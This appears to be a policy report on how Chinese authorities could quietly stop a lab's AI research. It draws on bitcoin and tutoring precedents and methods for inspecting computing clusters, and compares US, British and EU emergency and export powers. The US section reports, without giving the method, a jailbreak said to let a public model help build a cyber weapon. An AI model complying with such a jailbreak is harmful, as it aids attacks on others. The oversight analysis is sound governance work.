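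Newer companies may also have more complicated ownership. WireScreen's *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traced the shareholders of five Chinese AI start-ups and found money from founders, technology companies and the state in all five.

In *State, society, and market*, Chen and Xu use case studies of content regulation and child protection to reject the idea that Chinese AI governance is a single system run from the top. Cheng and Lim reach a similar conclusion. Both studies are persuasive about routine regulation, but neither tests what happens when leaders regard a project as a serious threat. A government that negotiates with companies in most years can still command them in a crisis, as China's did with Ant. Cheng and Lim also acknowledge that public documents do not capture every channel of state influence.

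### Quietly stopping a research programme

Suppose officials want a private lab to stop using AI agents to design its next model. The lab has no product awaiting registration and has broken no data rule. The informal channels offer different advantages:

| Channel | Speed | Inside knowledge | Secrecy and deniability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party branch | Fast for information, uncertain for a halt | Potentially high | High; members can report privately |
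| Golden share | Depends on board meetings | High if the board discusses research | Moderate; company registers show the share but not the discussion |
| Summons or private instruction | Hours or days | Low unless the lab explains its work | High for a private call, low for an announced summons |
| Pressure on an executive | Immediate once officials act | Depends on what the person reveals | A quiet threat is deniable; a disappearance soon attracts attention |
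| Party commission | Fast if leaders agree | Depends on reports from ministries | High, although many ministries must learn of the decision |

Officials would probably combine Party oversight with informal instructions. A Party member in the lab could report a project, and a ministry could then ask the founder to stop it. If the founder refused, a Party commission could have several ministries delay approvals the company needed. The founder might comply within a day, long before officials could draft a new rule.

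Secrecy would help officials avoid alarming investors or revealing a dangerous discovery to other countries. Secrecy would be harder to maintain at a listed lab such as Zhipu or MiniMax. Instructions given to several large companies also tend to leak, as instructions about Nvidia chips did.

Officials can deny an order they never put in writing, but a lab can also obey only part of it and later say that it misunderstood. The lab could rename the project or have its engineers run the same experiments in smaller batches. The Party branch might notice, but its members work for the lab and may want the project to succeed. To be confident that the agents had stopped, officials would need to send inspectors skilled enough to read the lab's computing records.

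## How fast earlier shutdown orders worked

China's closest precedent for closing large computing sites is its 2021 ban on bitcoin mining. That summer the government also ended most for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Both industries shrank sharply within months. But officials had worried about each for about three years before acting, and some of the banned work soon resumed in secret.

A claim that Beijing acts fast can refer to any of four intervals. The first runs from the first official concern to a firm order. The second and third both start at the order, with one ending at the first compliance and the other at near-full compliance. The fourth runs from compliance until the banned activity returns covertly (leakage) or officials relax the order.

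### The ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Their combined computing power, called the hashrate, is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses a second. A large mine resembles a data centre and uses as much electricity.

Beijing first tried to end bitcoin mining through persuasion. In January 2018 a central task force instructed provinces to "actively guide" companies out of the industry, according to *China moves to shutter bitcoin mines* (Wildau, 2018). The instruction had little visible effect, partly because some local governments were attracting miners with cheap power and tax breaks. In 2019 the NDRC put mining on a draft list of industries to phase out, then dropped it from the final version.

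The orders of 2021 were much firmer:

| Date in 2021 | Who acted | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Inner Mongolia's planning, industry and energy agencies | Close existing mines by the end of April |
| 21 May | A State Council committee on financial stability | "Crack down" on mining and trading, with no deadline |
| 9 June | Changji prefecture in Xinjiang | Close mines in one industrial park by 2 p.m. that day |
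| 9 June | Qinghai's industry department | Close all mines and cut their power |
| 18 June | Sichuan's planning and energy agencies | Close 26 companies by 20 June, then find the rest |
| 3 September | NDRC and ten other central bodies | Ban new projects and phase out existing ones nationwide |

Inner Mongolia acted against Bitcoin mining before the central government did because it had energy-saving targets to meet, according to Caixin's *Bitcoin Mining’s Days Are Numbered in One China Province* (2021). The State Council first targeted mining companies in its May statement, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. Nineteen days later, officials in Xinjiang were giving mines only hours to close (The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down after China's crackdown* (2021)).

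Sichuan relied on its power companies to stop cryptocurrency mining. Ye and Feng, in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*, describe an order that gave the state grid company two days to shut down 26 named firms. Provincial planners tracked electricity use and reported every day. Power suppliers also had to investigate their other customers, cut off any miners at once and report the results by 25 June.

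Three of the five largest mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power, lost 10% to 22% of that power (their hashrate) within a day of the order, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge on Sichuan shutdown* (2021). Chinese media reported that suppliers cut power to every mine in Sichuan at midnight on 20 June. A former miner told the news agency AFP that working groups had come to check that operators had shut down and removed their machines (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021).

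Most mines had closed before Beijing issued its first national document with detailed requirements, a notice that ranks below a ministry rule. The NDRC published the notice on 24 September and made the ban on new mines a criterion for judging local governments' energy saving, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). That gave local leaders a career reason to enforce the ban.

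### How much mining stopped

The best-known figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge:

| Month | China's share of world hashrate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

China's share had fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the central order, so the ban cannot explain the whole decline. The zero is also misleading. The centre located miners using data from four pools, which covered about 37% of the network (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). A miner in Sichuan who connected through a proxy server in Germany would appear to be in Germany.

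Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) acknowledges this weakness, noting that the return from zero to 30 EH/s in a single month was too abrupt for miners to have found or built that many hidden sites. Many had probably kept running behind foreign proxies and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer.

Anyone can estimate the total hashrate from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, so it provides a check that does not depend on miners' locations. It fell by 38% in June 2021 (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). If miners elsewhere had held steady and China had still had its April share of 46%, about five-sixths of Chinese mining would have stopped. This rough estimate suggests that the shutdown was real and very large, even if it was never complete. The hashrate reached its lowest point on 27 June, 37 days after the central order.

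Some of the mines then started up again. Judging from the Cambridge figures, Chinese miners averaged about 41 EH/s in June, a month in which many mines closed. The 30 EH/s in September was about three-quarters of that. Many other miners shipped their machines abroad, and by December the world's hashrate had almost fully recovered.

Covert mining has continued. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had regained third place with 14% of world hashrate (carried by GulfBase, 2025). The research firm CryptoQuant put the figure at 15% to 20%. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. Miners were using surplus power in Xinjiang, and an industry source said that local governments' over-investment in data centres had also helped.

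Chinese officials have kept trying to stop Bitcoin mining. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, links a fall of about 13% in Chinese capacity to shutdowns in Xinjiang in December 2025. The latest estimate, in Philpot's update for the third quarter of 2026, gives China 12.2% of the world total, or about 115 EH/s. That capacity is nearly three times the June 2021 average, although newer machines do far more calculations with the same electricity.

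These later estimates combine pool data with sales of mining machines and the software that miners install, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). The Cambridge series uses a different method, so close comparisons between the two are unreliable. Still, both sets suggest that the ban permanently reduced China's share of mining but did not end mining there.

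### The ban on for-profit tutoring

The government had tried to restrain tutoring companies since at least August 2018, when the State Council issued national rules on them. On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a much stricter policy. It covered pupils in the nine years of compulsory schooling and took effect the same day, according to WilmerHale's *China Releases “Double Reduction” Policy in Education Sector* (2021).

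Existing companies that taught school subjects had until the end of 2021 to register as non-profits (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *China launches education industry reforms*, 2021). They could no longer raise money on stock markets. Officials would not approve new ones, Caixin (2021) reported.

Investors reacted before the policy was official. When the text leaked on 23 July, the New York shares of New Oriental and TAL Education, two of the largest companies, fell by 54% and 71% in one day. ByteDance began laying off tutoring staff in early August. Closing the classrooms took longer:

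| Date | Fall in physical tutoring centres | Fall in online providers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2021 | 83.8% | 84.1% |
| End of February 2022 | 92% (from about 124,000 to 9,728) | 87% (from 263 to 34) |

The December figures come from a ministry statement republished by the Jiangsu Education Department (2021), and the later ones come from *Number of tutoring institutions plummets* (Zou, 2022). By then, all 25 listed tutoring companies had stopped teaching school subjects to these pupils.

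The education ministry counted institutions, including those that had switched to other business, rather than the lessons children still took. By its own figures, spending on legal tutoring in school subjects fell by only 40% in two years (China Daily). Including illegal lessons would make the fall smaller.

By September 2021, about six weeks after the tutoring order, the ministry was warning local officials about tutors who posed as live-in household staff or taught small groups whose parents shared the cost. Some schools later broke the rules too. *After School Tutoring Persists Despite “Double-Reduction” Policy*, by Nguyen and Feng, describes a pupil who called the local education authority more than ten times in an hour to report his school for holding extra classes.

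The tutoring order removed the large companies from the market, but parents still had reasons to pay for tutoring. People in the industry told South China Morning Post reporter Feng that competition for a good education was as fierce as before. Some bitcoin mining also continued despite the order to stop, because cheap power and a high bitcoin price kept it profitable.

### The four intervals compared

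The table adds three orders against single companies. Its first column requires the most judgement, because official concern rarely begins on a particular day.

| Case | Concern to order | Order to first compliance | Order to near-full compliance | Compliance to leakage or relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | About 3 years and 4 months | At most 19 days; hours to 2 days after a local order | About 5 weeks | Covert mining within weeks; ban still in force |
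| School tutoring | About 3 years | Less than 2 weeks | About 7 months | Covert lessons within 6 weeks of the order, before most closures |
| Ant's share sale | 10 days after Jack Ma's speech | Same day | Same day for the sale; over 2 years for the restructuring | None known |
| Didi's new users | 2 days after its listing | Within days | Within days | Relaxed after about 18 months |
| Sale of Manus to Meta | About 4 months after the announcement | 3 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months | None known |

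Orders against a single company worked fastest when they blocked something that needed outside permission or a public platform, such as a share listing or an app store. The Manus order took longer because the parties had to undo a completed deal. In the two industry-wide cases, officials took years to settle on a firm policy but only weeks or months to enforce most of it.

Beijing eventually acted firmly in all five cases, so they probably make its orders look more effective than they usually are. The 2018 instruction on Bitcoin mining also had central backing, but it had no deadline and no power cuts to enforce it. A year and a half later, China still had three-quarters of the world's hashrate.

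How quickly officials ordered AI research to stop would depend on what caused their concern. They could respond to a public disaster within days, as they did when they ordered He Jiankui to stop his gene-editing work. The mining and tutoring cases suggest that if worry about automated AI research grew gradually, officials might spend years on milder measures first.

### How far the mining case applies to AI

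Frontier training would be harder to hide than mining. Mining machines work independently, so a hundred sheds with ten machines each can do the same work as one hall with a thousand. The Cambridge researchers name small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity as the main ways Chinese miners escaped detection. The chips in a large training run depend on one another's results, so splitting them among sheds would slow the work severely. A lab therefore needs one large cluster, or a few with very fast connections, and such sites are hard to hide from the state.

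A halt on large training runs might therefore hold better than the mining ban did. Once officials had identified the clusters, they could probably stop most runs within days, though AI research could continue in other ways.

Researchers can test many ideas for a better training method on a few dozen or a few hundred chips. They could do this work in an ordinary server room or on part of a cluster that officials had left open for medical research. Progress would be slower without large runs to confirm the results, but the lab could keep a list of promising methods for when the halt ended.

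A lab that wants to move abroad only has to copy its model weights, whereas cryptocurrency miners had to ship heavy machines. At one byte per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive.

**Rented overseas computing.** The miners took months to move abroad because they needed new sites and power contracts. A lab with an account at a foreign data centre could start work there much sooner. The American restrictions of November 2026 make this harder, but they apply to advanced American chips, and some experiments can run on other hardware.

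**State-backed labs.** State ownership did not guarantee compliance with orders to stop cryptocurrency mining. In November 2021 the NDRC announced that it would next pursue state-owned bodies that mined, according to Forkast. Local governments have far more invested in AI than they had in mining. A plan issued by Chongqing's city government in June 2026 calls for clusters of 10,000 chips, built with Xinjiang, and for links between regional and national platforms that allocate computing work. Those platforms could help officials stop jobs on state-run chips. But the officials would be halting projects that their superiors had told them to build, so they might ask for exemptions or report that they had complied before the work had stopped.

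Even a little noncompliance could defeat the purpose of an AI halt. If one lab in ten secretly continued to develop a dangerous system, the danger might be almost as great as before, whereas the government still saved most of the electricity used for cryptocurrency mining even if a tenth of miners kept working.

### Checking that one line of research has stopped

A bitcoin-mining machine can do almost nothing else, so inspectors who found one running knew that its owner was breaking the rules. An AI chip can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, and cutting the power would stop both.

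China has some experience of policing a single use of shared computers. The 2021 mining notice forbade cryptocurrency mining under the guise of running a data centre, according to China Justice Observer. In 2022 Shanghai's industry and planning commissions told data centre operators to check their own sites, stop any mining by themselves or their customers, and sign a pledge by 25 June. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. Operators could easily check for mining because mining computers have to stay in contact with a mining pool or the bitcoin network, whereas AI experiments need no such outside contact.

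Suppose officials have told a lab with 10,000 chips to stop using AI agents to develop new models, while its chatbot and a medical project continue. An inspector could start with the records of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. Over 30 days the cluster has 7.2 million chip-hours available. If the scheduler's records account for 6.5 million but the inspector estimates from the power meters that the chips were busy for 7 million, half a million are unexplained, enough to keep almost 700 chips working all month.

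The lab could edit its own records, so the inspector would also need data from equipment the lab does not control, such as sealed power meters and network monitors. Network traffic helps distinguish the main kinds of work. Chips in a large training run exchange data in regular bursts, day and night, while chatbot traffic rises and falls with the number of users.

Next, the inspector could examine a random sample of jobs. If 100 of the 5,000 jobs listed by the scheduler in a month belonged to the banned programme, a sample of 100 would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. With only 10 banned jobs, the chance would drop to about 18%. For each training job in the sample, the inspector could take two saved copies of the model and rerun the training between them with the declared code and data. A large mismatch between the result and the later copy would suggest that the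 lab had lied about the job.

The agents' activity would be less certain evidence. They call a language model thousands of times without a customer query and start experiments when no engineer is at work, but a permitted coding assistant also makes many internal calls. Officials would need a rule that inspectors could check, for example that no agent may start a training job without a named engineer's approval. An inspector could then look for the approval and ask the engineer to explain the experiment, since an engineer who couldn't explain it probably approved it without reading it.

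These checks would need continued access, because a lab could pause the programme during a single visit. They could give officials good reason to believe that no large banned run was using the cluster, but would reveal much less about whether a few researchers were still testing the same ideas on a dozen chips elsewhere.

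## Speed and legal limits compared with the United States, Britain and the European Union

Beijing's quickest orders against single companies took effect within a day or a few days. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to take its two most capable public models offline within hours, although no president had declared an emergency and no judge had heard the company first. Speed alone therefore does not distinguish China from Western governments. It also matters who signs an order, what officials must prove, how long the order lasts and what the company can do about it afterwards.

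### The American order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos 5 could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Fable 5 was a version for the general public that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Shortly after their release, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

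The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times, describes threats of criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary.

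Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government. Both models were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

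Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic understood the letter to concern a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It had seen the technique find a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives the government's side, as told by the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

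| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the letter and disables both models |
| 15 June | Its technical staff meet Commerce officials |
| 18 June | Four members of the House of Representatives question the order |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sues |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
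| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to customers |

The controls lasted 18 days (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). In return for their removal, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. Lutnick had reserved the right, in his letter of 26 June, to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

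### The legal basis and its critics

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. The letter binds the company at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had earlier sent Nvidia such letters about chip exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, but not the use of an "is informed" letter.

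The letter relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets officials require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied that regulation to foreigners from every country, so a Canadian lawyer using Fable 5 to check a contract needed a licence too.

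It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it, since the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

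Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best argument for treating access to Fable 5 as an export. A foreign lab can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation, so access might amount to handing over the technology. But export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. By analogy, the mere possibility of distillation would not make every conversation with Fable 5 an export.

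Rozenshtein still found the authority plausible on its face and considered the model weights the clearest case. An order limited to the weights would have been easier to defend, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, not ordinary customers.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also objected to the procedure, asking whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not conducted a review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said another part of the department had assessed the model's risks.

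### What the order left untouched

Lutnick's letter named two finished models. It did not limit Anthropic's computing power or forbid the company to train another model. American employees could keep using Mythos 5 inside the company, for example to design experiments for its successor. An AI agent is presumably not a "foreign person", so a team of Americans could have let agents do much of that work.

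The order did affect internal research, because it restricted the lab's foreign staff. For example, a French researcher on a work visa could not lawfully use either model without a licence, even in San Francisco. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might exclude some of the people needed to fix the fault. Lutnick's letter of 26 June removed this restriction for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, so the restriction on Fable 5 lasted the full 18 days.

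Mayer Brown notes that the letter, read broadly, could cover foreign employees who build or maintain a lab's AI systems. Since American labs employ many foreign scientists, the US government could slow a lab down by sending it a letter for each new model. China's controls on dual-use goods give its officials a similar power, because they also treat sharing controlled items with foreign staff as an export. Neither country's export law gives officials a clear way to stop a project carried out entirely within the country by its own citizens.

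### What an American court might have done

Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court therefore decided whether the order was lawful.

The case would have been difficult. American companies usually challenge an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges cancel decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. But the U.S. Code exempts most export control decisions from that Act, including its provisions on court review, so a challenger would have had to rely mainly on the Constitution or persuade a judge that the department had plainly exceeded its statutory powers.

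A different dispute suggests how a constitutional claim might have gone. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using its products and declaring the company a supply chain risk. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found most of these measures unlawful. The judge held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair procedure.

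Under that ruling, a company in Anthropic's position should receive notice, see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to reply before the government labels it a security risk. Officials can skip these steps only if they show real urgency. They had not shown it, partly because the military decided when to deploy new Anthropic models. Within about four weeks of the first measure, the court had already blocked the measures while the case continued.

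Anthropic could have made a similar complaint about the June letter, since it contained no reasons and the company had received only verbal evidence. But the government would have had a better case for urgency, because Fable 5 was already in public use and a working jailbreak could spread within hours. If Sacks was right that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, they could also argue that they had warned the company.

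A judge might have ordered the department to disclose its evidence and hear Anthropic while leaving the controls in force. On 18 August, an appeals court took a similar approach with Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court ruled for Hesai on procedure but sent the decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling it. A win for Anthropic on procedure alone might not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner than the negotiations did.

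### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broader control over dealings with foreigners. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it earlier by joint resolution, but the president can veto that resolution, so opponents may need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

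An order under the Act can take effect the same day. It could block a foreign investor's deal with a lab or stop the lab from serving customers in a hostile country. The Act would be a poor basis for halting a project with American staff, money and computers, because its powers depend on a foreign interest. It also protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, according to the Harvard Law Review.

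The Defense Production Act has no such foreign requirement. It lets the president, or officials acting for him, make companies put government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. If the military needed a cloud company's chips, the government could make the company put military work ahead of a private lab's training run. This might delay the lab for months, even without an order to stop its research.

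The Act is better suited to directing a lab than to closing it. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits it wanted. The court later observed that this threat was hard to reconcile with his claim that Anthropic endangered national security. Officials could try to justify a halt by "allocating" a lab's computers to nobody. They would face the same objection as under China's mobilisation law, that idle computers do not help defence. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, whereas the 2018 export control law has no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

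Compensation is limited under all three laws. The US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, but courts have usually refused to treat export controls and sanctions as such a taking. Anthropic would have struggled to recover the income it lost in June.

### Britain's emergency regulations

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 could reach unreleased research more directly than the American letter did. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event or situation threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

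The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. Ministers must also need new powers urgently because existing law may be too slow or too weak. These conditions could easily be met if an AI system in a London lab were about to disable hospital networks, but they would be much harder to meet for a training run that might produce a dangerous model in six months.

British emergency regulations can ban specified activities, which could include training or running a model. They can also allow the government to take property, with or without compensation. The government must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Even with approval, they end after 30 days. Ministers can make new regulations if the emergency continues, but these must meet the same conditions.

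Courts can strike down the regulations, including for breaching human rights, because the Act does not give the regulations the protected status of a law passed by Parliament. No government used Part 2 in the Act's first two decades, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how strictly judges would apply the tests. A minister could probably stop a lab within a day, but would have to persuade Parliament to approve the regulations almost immediately.

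### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole European market. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

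The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act mainly cover models that companies place on the European market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before release, as well as models built only for scientific research. The Commission would therefore have no clear ground to stop a lab in Paris from training a model for its own researchers.

The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a threshold of 10^25 operations, so the Commission can learn of a model before its training ends. The Act does not require the developer to get permission to train it. The threshold is a tenth of the computing condition in China's draft export rules.

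The EU's AI Act contains no emergency procedure for halting a training run. Before requiring a company to withdraw a model, the European Commission would normally need to evaluate the model and hear the company, which could take weeks or months. The company could then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and suspend it in the meantime. To win damages, the company would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, so an ordinary mistake by the Commission might not be enough.

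### Contesting an order in China

Chinese law also lets companies challenge official orders. If MIIT ordered a private lab to suspend its work, the lab would have 60 days to request administrative reconsideration, an internal review of the decision. The request would go to MIIT itself, because central ministries review their own orders. MIIT would then have 60 days to decide, or 90 in a complex case.

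If the lab lost on reconsideration, it could sue within 15 days or ask the State Council for a final ruling. It could also skip reconsideration and sue within six months of learning of the order. MIIT would have to prove that its order was lawful. The court could cancel the order for weak evidence, faulty procedure, misuse of the law or abuse of power.

The usual time limit for a first judgment is six months, so a lab that tried reconsideration first could wait about nine months. The order would normally stay in force throughout. A judge may suspend it if it would cause irreparable damage, but only if suspension would not harm national or public interests. MIIT would probably argue that any pause in a security order would harm those interests.

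China's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing challenges to acts of state. The Supreme People's Court defines these as acts in the state's name on defence or foreign affairs, along with measures such as declaring an emergency or general mobilisation. A requisition under a mobilisation order might fit this definition, but an ordinary MIIT order would not fit merely because it mentioned national security.

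The law also bars lawsuits against decisions that apply to everyone. If the State Council suspended all training runs above a certain size, a lab could not sue to overturn the rule. It might have to break the rule and then challenge the penalty. Labs also cannot challenge final decisions from data and foreign investment reviews in court, and a lab that had received only informal advice might have no decision to challenge.

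### Hearings before penalties

A formal suspension can be slower in China than Lutnick's letter was in the United States. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, officials must tell a company the facts, reasons and legal basis of a proposed penalty and listen to its defence. If they plan to suspend its business, revoke its licence or impose a large fine, the company has five working days to demand a hearing, and officials must give seven working days' notice of that hearing. Lutnick's letter allowed less than two hours for compliance and no hearing.

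Chinese officials can avoid this delay by choosing another measure. Orders to correct a fault and interim restrictions during a cybersecurity review do not normally count as penalties, so either could make a lab pause before any hearing. Officials can also temporarily seal premises or equipment where a law gives them that power, usually for 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more. After an accident, the emergency laws allow them to close a site within hours.

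The CAC's position is less clear than MIIT's because the CAC belongs to both the Party and the state. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) found that the CAC generally followed the procedures for state agencies but was much less open than those agencies. The CAC's 2017 rules gave companies the right to a hearing before a large fine or the loss of an online news licence, and the right to appeal or sue (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2017).

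DigiChina criticised the CAC for not updating those rules after lawmakers strengthened the Administrative Penalty Law in 2021. The CAC updated them in 2023, and Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2023) describes new procedures for investigations, hearings and penalties in data cases. On paper, a lab facing a CAC penalty now has much the same rights as one facing an MIIT penalty.

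The Didi case suggests that these rights can offer little protection in a security matter. The rules in force when the review began allowed about three and a half months for a contested case, but the CAC took more than a year. It then withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Because outsiders could not read the reasoning, Didi could hardly challenge it publicly, and other companies could not learn from it what the limits were.

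### Compensation and the Private Economy Promotion Law

If officials unlawfully suspend a lab's business, the State Compensation Law entitles the lab to its necessary running costs during the closure. These can include rent, wages for essential staff and equipment depreciation. If the lab's servers cost 2 billion yuan and lost their value evenly over five years, the lab could claim 100 million yuan in depreciation for a three-month closure. It could not claim the profits it expected from a new model. It would get nothing under this law if the suspension was lawful.

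The Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May 2025, gave private companies more written protection. It requires officials to avoid disrupting normal business during investigations, or to keep disruption to a minimum. They must follow legal limits when they seize property or detain people, and must pay fair compensation when they requisition property for the public interest. Companies that dispute a compulsory measure may complain, seek reconsideration or sue.

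The law would help a lab most as support for another claim. For example, if inspectors removed every server to examine one dataset, the lab could cite the law to argue that they had caused needless disruption. But the law doesn't create a special court or automatically suspend a disputed order. It mostly sends companies back to the existing procedures, and a lab still cannot challenge a security decision that it could not challenge before May 2025. The law also places the development of the private economy under the Party's leadership.

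### Companies that do not sue

There is no public record of a technology company suing a central Chinese regulator over an order that stopped or restricted its business. Two days after its record antitrust fine in 2021, Alibaba said it would not appeal, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Alibaba Group slapped with US$2.8bn antitrust fine, no plans to appeal*. Ant and Didi also accepted their penalties.

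Companies and investors have sued Chinese regulators in other cases. The video software company Qvod challenged a fine of 260 million yuan from Shenzhen's market regulator and lost its final appeal in 2018. That year Beijing's high court cancelled a penalty of about 130 million yuan against an investor, Su Jiahong, because the central securities regulator had not properly investigated his alleged insider trading. So a central agency can lose in court, at least when the case concerns one person's share trades and top leaders have no obvious stake in it.

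In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), the legal scholar Angela Zhang describes Chinese technology firms as skilled at lobbying before a crackdown but compliant once it begins. They seek support from senior leaders and play regulators off against each other. Courts provide little oversight of these regulators, which raises the risk of excessive enforcement. An AI lab would therefore probably contest a halt privately before officials announced it and accept it publicly afterwards.

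### Where China's advantage lies

China's advantage is arguably speed. Officials can tell a founder by telephone to stop a project, even if it has no foreign connection and no model on the market. They can also mobilise power companies, banks and local governments at the same time, as they did against bitcoin miners. An American president would probably need a new law, or a very bold reading of an existing one, to stop domestic AI training across a whole industry.

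The June order weakens that case, because a single American official changed the status of two models in one evening, and Chinese agencies have rarely moved faster against a company. Zhang's research also suggests that Chinese regulators are often slow to act. They avoid confronting an industry while top leaders want it to grow, so problems build up until a crisis brings a sudden and severe response. China's advantage in speed is greatest once its leaders have decided to act, and for research that American law does not clearly cover.

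The evidence better supports the view that Chinese orders face less challenge once issued. Within 11 days of the June letter, members of both American parties had demanded to know its legal basis and a customer had sued. In Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, a court blocked the government in about four weeks. Didi, by contrast, is not known to have gone to court.

Anthropic recovered its models after the June order by negotiating and making promises, much as a Chinese company might. American checks did not end the order. Kessler told Congress that other labs now knew his bureau had tools to use if they did not cooperate. An American company that depends on government goodwill may also decide a lawsuit is too risky.

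The difference would matter most in a long halt. A few days may be enough to contain a newly discovered jailbreak, and the American letter provided that. Stopping automated AI research might take years, during which an American order would face lawsuits, elections and new legislation. A Chinese order could continue for as long as the leadership supported it and officials could enforce it.

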